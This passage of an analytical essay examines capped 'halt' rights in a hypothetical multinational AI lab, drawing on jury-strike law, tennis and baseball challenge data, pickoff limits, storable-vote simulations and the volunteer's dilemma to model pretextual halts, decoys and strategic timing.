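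When strikes are limited, a discriminatory strike also leaves fewer for other purposes. Kostyshak and Sukhatme discuss a 2012 study by Anwar and colleagues of two other Florida counties. Juries drawn from all-white pools were 16 percentage points more likely to convict Black defendants than white ones. The gap disappeared if the pool contained even one Black person, whether or not that person served. One possible explanation is that the prosecutor used a strike on the Black candidate and had fewer left for white candidates who favoured the defence. A halt made on a pretext likewise uses up part of a government's veto budget, even if nobody detects the motive.

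### Applying the three steps to halts

A lab that borrowed the Batson rule would first have to name the forbidden purpose. The obvious choice is commercial or strategic advantage.

A competitive motive is harder to police than a racial one. A prosecutor may strike jurors to win, as long as he doesn't choose them by race, but a member may not halt the lab to gain a competitive advantage. Members may also disagree about who gains from a delay. Before each checkpoint, the lab would need to record which members' companies stood to gain if the work went ahead and which from a delay.

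To make the first showing, the member hurt by a halt would have to present facts suggesting a forbidden purpose. These might include a run of halts against the same rival, or a halt over an issue the halting member had never raised, called two days before the rival's launch.

The halting member would then have to give a neutral reason. The lenient standard in *Purkett* would be a poor choice here, because almost any advanced model will have some odd test result that a member can cite. Stevens's standard would be better, since it would require a specific reason related to the model in question. If the reason rests on secret intelligence, the member could show that intelligence to a small group that all the governments trust, provided they can agree on one.

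At the third step, the judge would compare the halted checkpoint with similar ones that the member let pass. In the earlier example, member A ignored a worrying cyberattack result in October to save its last halt, then used that halt in December to delay a safe release. If A gave cyberattacks as its reason in December, its partners could ask why it had accepted a worse result two months before, and the comparison would correctly suggest that the reason was a pretext.

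The lab could also use another kind of evidence from *Flowers* by recording each member's questions and checking whether the member examined its rival's models far more closely than its own companies' models. It could run the same tests at every checkpoint to prevent members from searching only their rivals' models for excuses.

Unlike a strike, a halt is followed by behaviour that can be evidence of the member's motive. A government with a real concern has a reason to spend the fourteen days testing the model, whereas one that only wants a delay has no such reason, although it might run a few tests for appearances.

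The procedure would have to be fast, because a judge can restore a struck juror before the trial starts, but the days lost to a fourteen-day halt can't be recovered. A finding within a few days could end a pretextual halt early, while a later one could affect only the member's future halts.

### Two halts a year provide too little evidence

Detecting a pattern takes many halts, and a halt budget limits how many a member can make. Suppose half of all checkpoints favour one rival. If a member chose its halts without regard to that rival, the chance that its first five would all fall on checkpoints favouring the rival would be (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Five in a row would be fairly good evidence of bias, but a member with two halts a year would take two and a half years to use five.

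After one year, the partners would have at most two halts to examine. If there were two, both would fall on the rival's checkpoints by chance a quarter of the time. Marshall's objection about prosecutors who need to strike only one or two people would apply to every member in every year.

The delay depends heavily on how often checkpoints favour the rival.

| Share of checkpoints that favour the rival | Halts in a row needed to bring the chance below 5% | Time needed at two halts a year |
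|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 4 in 5 | 14 | 7 years |

The last row may be the most realistic for a lab that contracts its work to companies in one leading country. If nearly every release helps that country's companies, nearly every halt will hurt them, whatever the member's motive.

Watching all nine members makes false accusations more likely. If each calls five halts and half of all checkpoints favour its main rival, the chance that at least one innocent member's halts all fall on checkpoints favouring its rival is 1 − (31/32)^9, or about 25%. To bring this below 5%, the lab would have to wait for eight such halts in a row, which takes four years. By then several governments may have changed, and a new one could fairly object to being held responsible for its predecessor's halts.

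A dishonest member can also mix pretextual halts with honest ones. If half its halts are pretexts aimed at the rival and the rest are honest, about three-quarters of its halts will hit the rival. The chance that the first five all do so is 0.75^5, or 24%, so the member would avoid the telltale run about three times in four.

The cap on halts in effect brings back the burden that the U.S. Supreme Court removed in 1986, when it stopped requiring evidence from case after case to show a forbidden motive. The count in the Flowers trials covered 42 prospective jurors, and a member allowed two halts a year would need 21 years to make 42 halts.

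The lab could get more evidence by asking each member to rate its concern at every checkpoint, whether or not it called a halt. This would produce twelve ratings a year from each member. Suppose six checkpoints favour the rival and six do not. If a member's ratings had nothing to do with the rival, the chance that the six highest would all fall on the rival's checkpoints is 1 in 924, and the chance that at least five would is about 4%. One year of ratings could therefore provide as much evidence as two and a half years of halts.

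The method works only if the rival's models are no more dangerous than the others, which the lab's own tests would have to confirm. Members would also learn to disguise the motives behind their ratings. A government gives up nothing by submitting a high rating, so it could occasionally give one to a friendly partner's model, much as a prosecutor can accept one Black juror to hide discrimination against others.

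### Why honest members may look inconsistent

The comparison test is also weaker when halts are limited. The test treats a member as suspect if the member halts one checkpoint but lets a similar one pass. Under a budget, an honest member will often do this, because its threshold for halting changes as halts and checkpoints run out.

For example, suppose a member has one halt left in November, and the stakes at each checkpoint are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the member follows the best policy, there is a one in eight chance that it will let November's checkpoint pass and then halt a less serious one in December. There is also a one in eight chance that it will use its halt in November and have none left for a more serious danger in December.

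Member A could give the excuse that it saved its halt in October in case something worse came up, and used it in December because it was about to expire. An honest member in the same position could truthfully say the same.

Some comparisons remain informative. Suppose a member with two halts uses one on a model in January, then lets a clearly graver danger pass in August with one halt left. The thresholds for halting in those situations were 0.79 in January and only 0.74 in August. A member that judged both dangers honestly and followed these thresholds would have halted the second model too. Letting a danger pass in December with an unused halt is even more revealing, since saving the halt has no value by then. But if the member has run out of halts, letting a model pass reveals nothing.

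A fair judge would therefore need to know how many halts the member had left and what it expected later in the year. Lawyers who choose jurors one at a time face a milder version of this problem. When they see all the candidates first, they have much less excuse for striking one person and accepting another with the same supposed flaw. Grouping a lab's decisions would make comparisons fairer for the same reason, but it would also cause the delays described earlier.

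### When safety and strategy are both real motives

Many suspicious halts will have mixed motives. A government may sincerely worry about a model and also welcome the harm a delay does to a rival. It may not know which motive was decisive.

Under *Flowers*, a strike is invalid if the forbidden motive played a substantial part in it. In a joint lab, the same test would cancel many justified halts, because a member whose companies compete with the model's developer will nearly always gain something from a delay. Washington's objective-observer rule would be stricter still, because an outsider *could* view commercial advantage as a factor in almost any halt of a competitor's model. The members that compete most closely with the developer would in practice lose the right to halt its models.

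Under a more forgiving test, a halt would stand if the member would have called it for safety reasons alone. Suppose A has one halt left in October, when the threshold is 0.63. If A's safety concern is worth 0.65 to it and the commercial gain another 0.1, the halt passes because the safety concern alone exceeds the threshold. If the safety concern is worth 0.3 and the commercial gain 0.4, the halt fails because A would have saved it if there had been no commercial gain.

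This test stops working in December, when the threshold is zero and even a tiny safety concern would justify using a leftover halt. A could gain 0.9 commercially and 0.01 in safety, and still truthfully say that it would have halted the model for safety alone. A judge could prevent this by requiring the safety concern to meet a fixed minimum in every month. But the judge would then have to decide how dangerous the model was, a decision that an unexplained halt leaves to the member.

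Wrongly cancelling a halt can also do more harm than wrongly blocking a strike. It may let a dangerous training run continue, whereas a juror seated after a blocked strike has at least survived any challenge for cause. This is a strong reason to keep the burden of proof on the accusing member and to allow a halt when the motives are mixed and the safety concern is substantial. Some pretextual halts will then succeed, but the budget still limits how much delay they can cause.

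## Evidence from tennis and baseball on saving limited challenges for high stakes

Tennis and baseball provide unusually good field evidence on how people use a capped right. Both sports limit how many times players can challenge an official's call. A camera system rules on each challenge within seconds, and researchers can calculate how much each call mattered from its effect on the score. The members of a joint lab, by contrast, might wait years to learn whether a partner's halts were honest.

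### The rule when a correct challenge is free

Both sports use a *refund rule*, under which a player who proves right keeps the challenge and only a player who proves wrong loses it. Let the stake v be what the player gains if the machine overturns the call. Let c be the opportunity cost of losing a challenge, and let q be the player's chance of being right. A challenge then wins v with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q, so it is worth making when

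qv > (1 − q)c

Adding qc to both sides and dividing by c + v gives

q > c/(c + v)

Higher stakes justify challenging with a weaker case. If the call is worth as much as a lost challenge, the player should be at least 50% sure. If the call is worth four times as much, 20% is enough, and if it is worth a quarter as much, the player needs to be 80% sure. At the end of the period, a lost challenge is worth nothing, so any chance of success justifies a challenge.

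Without a refund, the player would lose c even when right, so q would have to exceed c/v. This makes little difference when the stakes are high. For a call worth four times a lost challenge, the required confidence rises only from 20% to 25%. The refund matters most for moderate and small stakes, because without it a player would never challenge a call worth less than c, even if certain of being right.

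### Two challenges per set in men's tennis

*On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) analysed 2,008 challenges from men's singles matches at 35 tournaments between 2006 and 2008, the first three years of the challenge system. Most tournaments gave each player two challenges per set, plus one more if the set went to a tiebreak, the deciding game at six games all. Unused challenges did not carry over to the next set. Players won 38% of their challenges.

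The records covered only the calls that players challenged, so the economists could not see how often players let a doubtful call pass. They inferred it from success rates. Suppose a player's chance of being right about a close call is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If he challenges whenever that chance exceeds 20%, he will win 60% of his challenges on average. If he waits until it exceeds 60%, he will win 80%. A lower success rate suggests that players were willing to challenge on weaker cases. This inference assumes that the mix of close calls stays the same, and it would fail if, for example, tired players saw the ball less clearly late in a set.

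| Less important points | Challenges won | More important points | Challenges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the set | 40.5% | Late in the set | 34.9% |
| One player leads the game 40–0 | 56.4% | Game level at 40–40 | 33.3% |
| Ordinary games | 38.7% | Tiebreaks | 26.5% |

The comparison between 40–0 and 40–40 is the most useful because both scores can occur at any stage of a set. Points late in a set and in tiebreaks matter more, but less of the set then remains in which a player might need a challenge.

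To separate the two effects, Abramitzky and colleagues measured each point's importance by how much winning it would change the player's chance of winning the match. Other things equal, success rates were 6 to 8 percentage points lower near the top of the range of importance than near the bottom. They were also 5 to 15 percentage points lower when the player had two challenges left than when he had one. Success rates rose with the number of points left in the set, as they should if players were saving challenges, but this effect was not statistically significant in comparisons of challenges within the same match.

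The clearest cases of end-of-period use were 37 challenges on the last point of a set, when the player would otherwise have lost the set. Players had no reason left to save these challenges, and won only 11 of them (30%).

Overall, players challenged too rarely, but this barely reduced their chances of winning. Abramitzky and colleagues estimated that the best possible strategy would raise a player's chance of winning the match by about 1.6 percentage points, and that players achieved 97% of this gain. Players who challenged just as often but ignored the importance of the point would have achieved 75%.

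The 97% figure is imprecise because it depends on how often players win when they challenge every close call, a rate the economists estimated from the 37 last-point challenges. When they tried rates from 25% to 35%, the share of the gain ranged from 89% to almost 100%. But with 11 wins in 37 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 46%.

Tennis is also a fairly easy test of saving. Only about 2% of points end in a close call, and a player who lost his last challenge at a typical moment had less than a 50% chance of facing another close call in that set. Challenging every close call until the challenges ran out would also have worked quite well. The players clearly directed their challenges to important points, but saving badly would rarely have hurt them much.

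### Reluctance that the formula does not explain

If every stake in a match doubled, v and c would both double and the required confidence would stay the same. A player should therefore be no more willing to challenge in a deciding set than at a similar score in an earlier set. But success rates were lower in later sets, which suggests that players challenged more freely, though this difference could be due to chance. Players who were ahead in the match also won more of their challenges, presumably because they challenged less.

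Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that a failed challenge embarrasses a player equally, however important the point, which discourages challenges most when little is at stake. At Wimbledon in 2008, Marat Safin challenged a serve that had landed almost 40 centimetres inside the line, and a BBC analyst later called it the worst challenge of all time. The press also tends to praise players with high success rates, although a high rate may just mean that a player challenges only obvious mistakes.

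In baseball's 2026 playoffs, teams used challenges more than in the regular season, and batters won more of them, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). The increase in challenges is a similar puzzle. A playoff game raises the value of present and future calls alike, so the formula doesn't predict more challenges. Players may have cared less about looking foolish when a title was at stake. They may also have improved with practice, or the playoff teams may have had better batters.

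### Baseball's first season of ball-strike challenges

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced the automated ball-strike system (ABS), which lets the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge such a call immediately. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, each team starts with two challenges and can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice. If a game goes beyond the usual nine innings, a team that has run out gets a new challenge for each extra inning.

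The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the full regular season, about 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 (54%). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, used the refund formula to judge these decisions. They measured stakes in *expected runs*, the average number of runs a team goes on to score from a given situation. The stakes differed widely between two first-inning calls. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike with two runners on base and let the call stand, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone and a successful challenge would have been worth 0.782 runs. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty,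 which gained his team 0.032 runs.

Either team would have lost about 0.09 runs from later corrections if its challenge had failed. To justify a challenge, Marte therefore needed a 10.3% chance of being right (0.090/0.872), while Lowe needed 72.6%. Marte probably should have challenged. Lowe's challenge succeeded, but that doesn't prove it was wise, because nobody knows how sure he was.

How confident a player needs to be also depends on how many challenges remain. For a call worth 0.10 runs at the start of the game, a home batter should be 47% sure if the team has two challenges and 61% sure if it has one. Those figures imply that a team loses about 0.09 runs of value when it loses one of two challenges and about 0.16 when it loses its last. Both amounts shrink as the game goes on.

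The league's published guidance, in Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, uses a simpler rule that sets the required confidence at 0.2/(0.2 + run value), so a player needs to be 40% confident to challenge a call worth 0.3 runs. This is the refund formula with c fixed at 0.2 runs throughout the game. If the estimates by Pipping-Gamón and colleagues are right, 0.2 is too high even for a team's last challenge in the first inning, and much too high in the ninth, so a player who followed the guidance would challenge too rarely.

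Players challenged too rarely by this standard. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built their policy from games before the mid-season break and tested it on 983 later games, including calls nobody challenged.

| | Players' actual decisions | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game, both teams | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Share won | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered per game | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy loses more challenges than the players did but recovers 18.5% more runs. So players achieved about 84% of what the policy would, compared with 97% in tennis, though the two studies measure different things. The baseball estimate keeps the recorded pitches fixed, although a corrected call could have changed what followed. It also depends on a model of how accurately players see the ball.

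A player who knew exactly where every pitch crossed the plate would never lose a challenge under a refund rule, and would recover 1.347 runs per game. The gain from the best policy to perfect knowledge is almost ten times the gain from players' actual timing to the best policy. If a lab's halts worked similarly, better tests of the models would help more than better advice on when to save a halt.

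### Do players save challenges for the highest stakes?

Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* has the most detailed figures by situation, covering 4,452 challenges up to mid-June. Players won 53.3% of them, close to the full-season rate. The site groups the challenges by *leverage*, which measures how much the current play could swing the game, with 1.0 as the average.

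| Leverage | Challenges | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,331 | 51.2% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1,293 | 56.7% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 776 | 51.7% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 678 | 56.6% |
| Above 2.5 | 374 | 46.5% |

Players won the smallest share of their challenges when the stakes were highest, as the formula predicts if they accept weaker cases when more is at stake. The success rate in the top band is about seven points lower than in the rest, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rate doesn't fall steadily as the stakes rise. It goes up, down, up and down again, and it is lower in the lowest band than the two bands on either side of 1.5 would suggest.

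Leverage may be a poor measure of the stake in a single call. It describes the state of the game, but a call's value depends heavily on the count, meaning the balls and strikes so far. A wrong call on a first pitch only shifts the count, while one on a full count, with three balls and two strikes, decides whether the batter is out or on base. Players won 58.9% of their challenges on first pitches and only 38.3% with a full count.

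This comparison is more convincing because both counts occur in every inning, and the drop appears for batters (51.2% to 36.6%) and for the fielding side (63.9% to 40.1%). Umpires call a larger or smaller strike zone depending on the count, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the extremes come at three balls with no strikes and at no balls with two strikes, with first pitches and full counts in between.

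### Spending at the end of the game

The figures by inning show a much larger change than the figures by leverage.

| Inning | Challenges with two left | Share won | Challenges with one left | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1,110 | 59.2% | 106 | 58.5% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,114 | 54.4% | 327 | 57.8% |
| 7 | 376 | 55.6% | 178 | 57.9% |
| 8 | 312 | 43.6% | 254 | 52.4% |
| 9 | 300 | 36.3% | 291 | 45.7% |

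Teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. Altogether, players made 40% more challenges in the ninth than in the first (591 against 423) but got slightly fewer calls corrected (242 against 258).

One would expect this pattern when a right is about to expire, though its timing is less expected. Losing a challenge matters less as the game goes on, so success rates should fall gradually from the start. Instead they stay fairly level until the seventh inning and then drop sharply. Players may be too reluctant to use their challenges for most of the game, becoming more willing only near the end.

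High stakes explain some of the late drop, since close games are often decided in the ninth. The two causes are hard to separate because the published tables don't show leverage and inning together. The same causes may also explain the odd result in the lowest leverage band, since many low-leverage calls presumably come late in one-sided games, when a call hardly matters but a saved challenge has even less use.

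Even though unused challenges expire, a team finished the game without making one in 9.3% of cases, because a hopeless challenge would have gained it almost nothing.

An older baseball rule gives evidence of what happens when a cap is lifted late in the period. Since 2014, managers have been able to challenge other calls, such as whether a runner was safe, but they start with only one challenge. In the final innings, a manager who has run out can still ask the umpires to review a call. FanGraphs found 39% more challenges in those innings, but only marginally more overturned calls. From 2014 to 2016, 40.4% of challenges in the late innings succeeded, compared with 49.6% overall.

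FanGraphs also concluded that managers should rarely save a challenge. Umpires got at least 99.6% of these calls right, so a better opportunity seldom arose, and a one-in-five chance of success was almost always enough to justify a challenge. Kevin Cash of the Tampa Bay Rays lost his first eleven challenges of 2015 by disputing anything that looked close, and FanGraphs defended his strategy.

### Who is challenging, and which calls they see

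Success rates can also change because of *selection*, meaning a change in who challenges or in which calls are available to challenge. For example, batters are less accurate than catchers, so if batters made a larger share of late challenges, the overall success rate would fall even if nobody changed strategy.

Selection also complicates the comparison between teams with one and two challenges left. Before the eighth inning, the two groups have nearly the same success rate, which suggests that teams do little to protect their last challenge. But a team with one left has already been wrong once, so it may have poorer judges of the strike zone or face a better umpire. Either would lower its success rate, which could hide some extra caution.

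Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by examining 146,725 occasions on which a player could have challenged. Players did so about 5% of the time. The study compared calls that looked equally likely to be wrong given the information available at the time. Teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, except that teams with two challenged somewhat more often when success looked very likely. The number of challenges left therefore had only a modest effect, although under the formula it should matter a good deal early in the game.

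Many clear mistakes also went unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged 19% to 30% of the time and fielders 31% to 65%. This doesn't prove players were saving challenges, since they may have missed the mistake or been unsure of it.

### What carries over to halts in a joint lab

Athletes respond to a cap on challenges roughly as the theory predicts. They challenge on weaker evidence when more is at stake and when their right to challenge is about to expire. Governments face the same incentives, so a lab should expect some members to halt work on thin evidence when a danger looks grave, and should expect a larger number of doubtful halts towards the end of the year.

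Judging a member by how often its halts turn out to be justified would be a mistake. Suppose the lab refunded justified halts, and a member valued stopping a dangerous model nine times as much as keeping a halt. It should then halt whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%, and nearly nine in ten of its halts just above that threshold would stop safe models. Partners that praised only high success rates, as the tennis press does, would encourage members to wait for obvious dangers. Under-use was the common error in both sports, even though a player whose challenge fails loses only that challenge and suffers some embarrassment.

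The players' skill is less likely to carry over. Tennis players get a verdict in 20 to 30 seconds and face the same kind of decision throughout their careers. A government with two halts a year would have neither advantage. Abramitzky and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying their results even to surgeons and pilots, who also decide often and learn quickly.

They also contrast tennis players with American football coaches. Romer (2006) found that coaches' fourth-down decisions were far from optimal, possibly because coaches worry about how a failed gamble will look to the team's owners. Ministers who answer to voters and allies are more like the coaches than the tennis players.

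Sport also has no shared danger. A call that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so a player who lets a mistake pass harms only his own side. A member that saves its halt may leave every country exposed to a dangerous model. A failed tennis challenge also delays the match by only half a minute, while a halt on a safe model delays the whole lab by fourteen days. The refund formula leaves out this delay. A member would add its own share of the delay to c, but it has no selfish reason to count its partners' losses.

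A tennis player could challenge a call just to rest or to break an opponent's momentum, much as a lab member could call a halt on a pretext. If many players did this, many challenges would be hopeless, but 92% concerned balls within ten centimetres of the line. The short delay probably helps to keep challenges honest, because a player gains little from half a minute's rest. A lab member could gain much more by delaying a rival's product for two weeks.

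Finally, refunding successful challenges works in sport because there is an accepted way to settle whether a challenge was right. Hawk-Eye, the camera system used in both sports, had an average error of 3.6 millimetres in laboratory tests of the tennis version, but the rules make its ruling final. A lab has no equivalent way to settle whether a halt was justified. If fourteen days of testing find nothing, the model may still be dangerous, and if the developers fix a flaw during the halt, the members may never agree on how serious it was.

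If verdicts are disputed, even a member that was right to halt may not get a refund. When a justified halt is refunded with probability r, the confidence required to halt becomes c/(v + rc). Refunding only half of justified halts, instead of all of them, raises this threshold from 50% to 67% when v equals c, but only from 20% to about 22% when v is four times c. An unreliable judge would therefore mainly discourage halts over moderate dangers, while a member that feared a catastrophe would halt almost as readily as before.

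## How other members respond when halts are scarce

The thresholds worked out earlier for a single member assume the rest of the lab carries on as before. But the other governments and the managers who plan the lab's work can see how many halts each member has left, and they can change what they propose, when they propose it and whether they use their own halts.

### Pressing a member whose halts are running low

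A member with fewer halts left will use one only when more is at stake, so its partners can push further without provoking a halt. Major League Baseball has provided a test of this since 2023, when it capped a right that had been unlimited.

A runner on first base takes a *lead* by standing several feet towards second base, which shortens his run if he tries to steal it. The pitcher can respond with a *pickoff attempt*, a throw to first base that puts the runner out if a fielder tags him before he gets back. Under the new rule, a pitcher can fail twice without penalty, but a third failed attempt gives the runner second base. The count of failed attempts restarts when a runner advances or the batter's turn ends.

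Powers, Ramani and colleagues (2026), in *Lead distance under a pickoff limit in Major League Baseball*, studied about 1.45 million pitches and pickoff attempts from the 2022 and 2023 seasons. Leads averaged 9.6 feet in 2022. In 2023 they averaged the same before any pickoff attempt but were longer after each attempt the pitcher used. The last two columns of the table come from a model of average players at the start of a batter's turn with nobody out.

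| Attempts the pitcher has used | Average lead in 2023 | Best lead against pitchers' actual habits | Best lead against a pitcher who makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 feet | 9.9 feet | 11.1 feet |
| 1 | 10.3 feet | 11.4 feet | 11.6 feet |
| 2 | 11.0 feet | 13.8 feet | 15.7 feet |

Selection could explain part of the growth in actual leads, because pitchers throw to first more often when the runner takes a long lead. But after adjusting for the players involved, including the runner's speed, Powers and colleagues also found that the odds of a steal attempt were about 2.5 times as high after one pickoff attempt and 5.3 times as high after two.

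Pitchers, meanwhile, attempted fewer pickoffs. For the same lead by the runner, the odds of an attempt fell by about half after one failure and by 87% after two. Even the odds of a first attempt were 38% lower than in 2022. Pitchers may have been saving their attempts, though the league also introduced a pitch clock and larger bases in the same year as the pickoff limit.

In the model, each pitch is a game between the runner and the pitcher. The runner chooses a lead, and the pitcher sees it and then either throws to first or pitches. The runner tries to maximize the runs his team scores in the inning, and the pitcher tries to minimize them. The runner should lengthen his lead until the pitcher does equally well with either choice, because beyond that point the pitcher does better by throwing to first.

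The runner's best lead off first base grows by only half a foot after the first failed pickoff attempt but by about four feet after the second, when another failure would give the runner second base. With three balls and two strikes on the batter, for example, the best lead after two attempts is 15.1 feet. A throw to first would then get the runner out about 20% of the time.

Runners and pitchers were both more cautious than was optimal in the model. Runners took shorter leads than they should have at every stage. Given those leads, pitchers should have thrown to first on 11.4% of opportunities but did so on only 5.6%. They also timed their throws poorly, throwing on 10.4% of the occasions when they should have and on 4.9% of those when they should not have.

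Against such cautious pitchers, a runner does best by extending his lead about 1.5 feet after the first attempt and another 2.5 feet after the second. Powers and colleagues simplify this to a Two-Foot Rule, under which a runner adds two feet after each attempt. Runners in 2023 added about 0.7 feet on average. An average team that fully exploited pitchers' habits would score about 12 more runs over a 162-game season, so the mistake has a small effect. The longest recommended leads are the least certain, because the data contain few leads beyond 14 feet.

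In a lab, the equivalent of a baserunner's longer lead is a bolder proposal, such as a larger training run or a release with weaker safeguards. In the running example, a member with two halts left in June would let through any plan in which its stake was below 0.68. With one halt left, that threshold would rise to 0.80, and with none the member would have to accept every plan. The largest change comes when the last safe use is gone, as in baseball.

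When a lab member runs out of halts, its partners can take more risks, as a base runner can when the pitcher has used up his free pickoff attempts. But the partners have a reason for restraint that the runner lacks, because a dangerous model threatens them too. They would therefore press hardest where the harm fell mainly on the member without halts, for example by releasing a model that could disrupt its main industry. They would also have longer to do it. A pitcher's allowance usually resets within minutes, whereas a government that used its second halt in March would have none until January.

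### Drawing halts out with decoys

Partners can also try to make a member use up its halts sooner by introducing a *decoy*, a proposal meant to draw out an opponent's votes or halts. The most detailed study of decoys concerns storable votes.

*Storable Votes and Judicial Nominations in the U.S. Senate* (Casella, Turban and Wawro, 2015) simulates a Senate with a 55-member majority and a 45-member minority. The Senate votes on five of the president's federal judicial nominees at a time, and each senator has five votes to divide among them. The president's party supports every nominee and the other party opposes them all, but senators care more about some nominees than others. Finding the ideal strategy for 100 senators was impractical, so the parties choose among seven simple rules, from one vote per nominee to all five votes on a single nominee. Each party uses the rule that does best against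 the other's.

When the list of nominees was fixed and the president came from the majority party, the minority's success depended on how much senators agreed about which nominees mattered.

| Agreement about which nominees matter most | Share of nominees the minority blocked |
|---|---|
| None, within or between parties | 18% |
| Some within each party, none between them | 40% |
| Some within each party, less between them | 35% |

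Agreement within the minority helps it concentrate its votes, while agreement between the parties helps the majority, which has more votes to spend on a nominee both sides care about. Casella and colleagues considered the last row the most realistic and used it to study decoys.

They then let the president choose the nominees. The best list for a majority-party president contained four people whom the majority strongly wanted and the minority only mildly opposed. The fifth was a decoy, whom the minority strongly opposed and the majority barely wanted. The minority spent its votes on blocking the decoy and always succeeded, but the other four were always confirmed, so it blocked only 20% of nominees.

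The minority could see the whole list before it voted, and it cared most about the decoy only because the other four nominees were fairly acceptable. The president therefore did not trick it into wasting votes. If the president instead chose five nominees whom the majority strongly supported and the minority strongly opposed, the minority would still block about one, but it might be one the majority badly wanted. The majority would then get 80% of its maximum possible gain, compared with 86% from the list with the decoy, and the minority's share would fall from 44% to 20.5%.

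A president who relies on decoys therefore has to moderate the rest of the list. Under ordinary majority voting, a president with a majority would have no such reason to consider the minority. But these are simulations with simple voting rules, and the Senate has never tried storable votes. Real senators might also resent an obvious decoy and vote differently.

Suppose the lab's managers want to carry out a training run in June in which member A has a stake of 0.75. If A still had two halts in June, its threshold would be 0.68 and it would stop the run. So in March the managers propose a reckless experiment that they hardly care about, in which A's stake is 0.80. That is above A's March threshold of 0.76, so A uses a halt. In June A has one halt left and a threshold of 0.80, so the training run goes ahead.

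The same limit applies as in the Senate. If A expected a June plan with a stake of 0.95, it would save its halts for that and might let the decoy pass. This would be less risky for a lab than for a president, because managers could drop an experiment they had never wanted, while a president would be stuck with an unwanted judge for life. Managers could also use the same decoy twice, because a halted plan can return after fourteen days, whereas a rejected nominee could not come back under the proposed Senate rules.

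### Choosing the order of checkpoints and splitting them

Managers may not need decoys if they can choose when the lab considers each plan. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied a committee whose chair sets the order of a known list of proposals. Each member has one regular vote on every proposal and one bonus vote for the whole list. The worry was that the chair would get the others to use up their bonus votes on early proposals and then push through a favourite.

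In theory, the order of proposals matters only if it reveals where the chair will use its own bonus vote. All the members know from the start how much they care about each proposal, so each can keep its bonus vote for the one it cares about most. If members learn, for example, that the chair always puts its favourite last, they tend to use their bonus votes on other proposals to avoid competing with the chair. This helps the chair a little. With three proposals and three or four voters, the chair could expect at most about 2% more than the other members.

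Casella tested this with 112 students at New York University, who voted on three proposals in groups of three or four. A computer chose the order of the proposals in some rounds, and a student chair chose it in others. The chairs put their favourite proposal first 39% of the time and last 42% of the time, and the other students rarely noticed any pattern. Being chair changed a student's earnings by less than 1%. Efficiency stayed close to the theoretical prediction.

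These results would apply if a lab published its whole calendar in January, with enough detail for members to judge each plan, but not if managers revealed checkpoints one at a time. Suppose A's stakes in the year's twelve plans are evenly spaced from 0.08 to 0.92. A has two halts and follows the thresholds in the running example, unaware that the managers control the order of the plans.

| What A knows and how managers order the plans | When A uses its halts | Total stake A collects |
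|---|---|---|
| A sees all the plans in January, in any order | On the two most serious plans | 1.77 |
| A sees one plan at a time, least serious first | August and October | 1.38 |
| A sees one plan at a time, most serious first | January and December | 1.00 |

When the plans become steadily more serious, A uses both halts before the two most serious plans arrive. When the most serious plan comes first, A stops it and then waits for another that is almost as serious. None comes, and A uses its last halt in December on the least serious plan of the year. A government that suspected manipulation would change its thresholds, but it would have to guess what the managers were doing.

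Managers can also split one decision into several. Suppose the lab wants to release a model in June, and A's stake in stopping the release is 0.9. A would halt it whether A had one or two halts left. If the managers release the model to half its users in June and the other half in July, A's stake might be 0.45 at each checkpoint. This is below A's thresholds in both months, so A halts neither release, even though the total harm is the same.

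Splitting works best when the parts can go ahead separately, such as releases in different countries. It works less well if each stage depends on the one before, because a single halt would then delay the whole sequence and A's stake in the first stage would remain close to 0.9. Casella left control over an agenda's content to later work, and the Senate simulation covers only the choice of nominees. Neither study tests splitting, so the concern about it rests on the logic of the thresholds.

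### Waiting for somebody else to use a halt

Partners may also do nothing, even when they agree with the worried member. Suppose several governments see the same danger and each has a halt left. One halt protects them all, so each would prefer that another government use its halt. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985.

Let v be what each member gains if anybody halts the checkpoint, and let c be what a member gives up by using one of its halts. Assume v is greater than c, so a member would halt the checkpoint if it were the only member. The n members decide at the same time without consulting each other. Let q be the probability that any given member does not halt.

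A member that halts gets v − c. A member that waits gets v unless all of the other n − 1 members also wait, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Waiting is therefore worth v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If all the members behave alike, some chance of halting and some chance of waiting can persist only if both choices are equally good:

v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This simplifies to qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v, so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n members wait is qⁿ, or

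(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

| Cost of a halt as a share of its benefit | Nobody acts, two members | Nobody acts, three members | Nobody acts, nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 46% | 56% |

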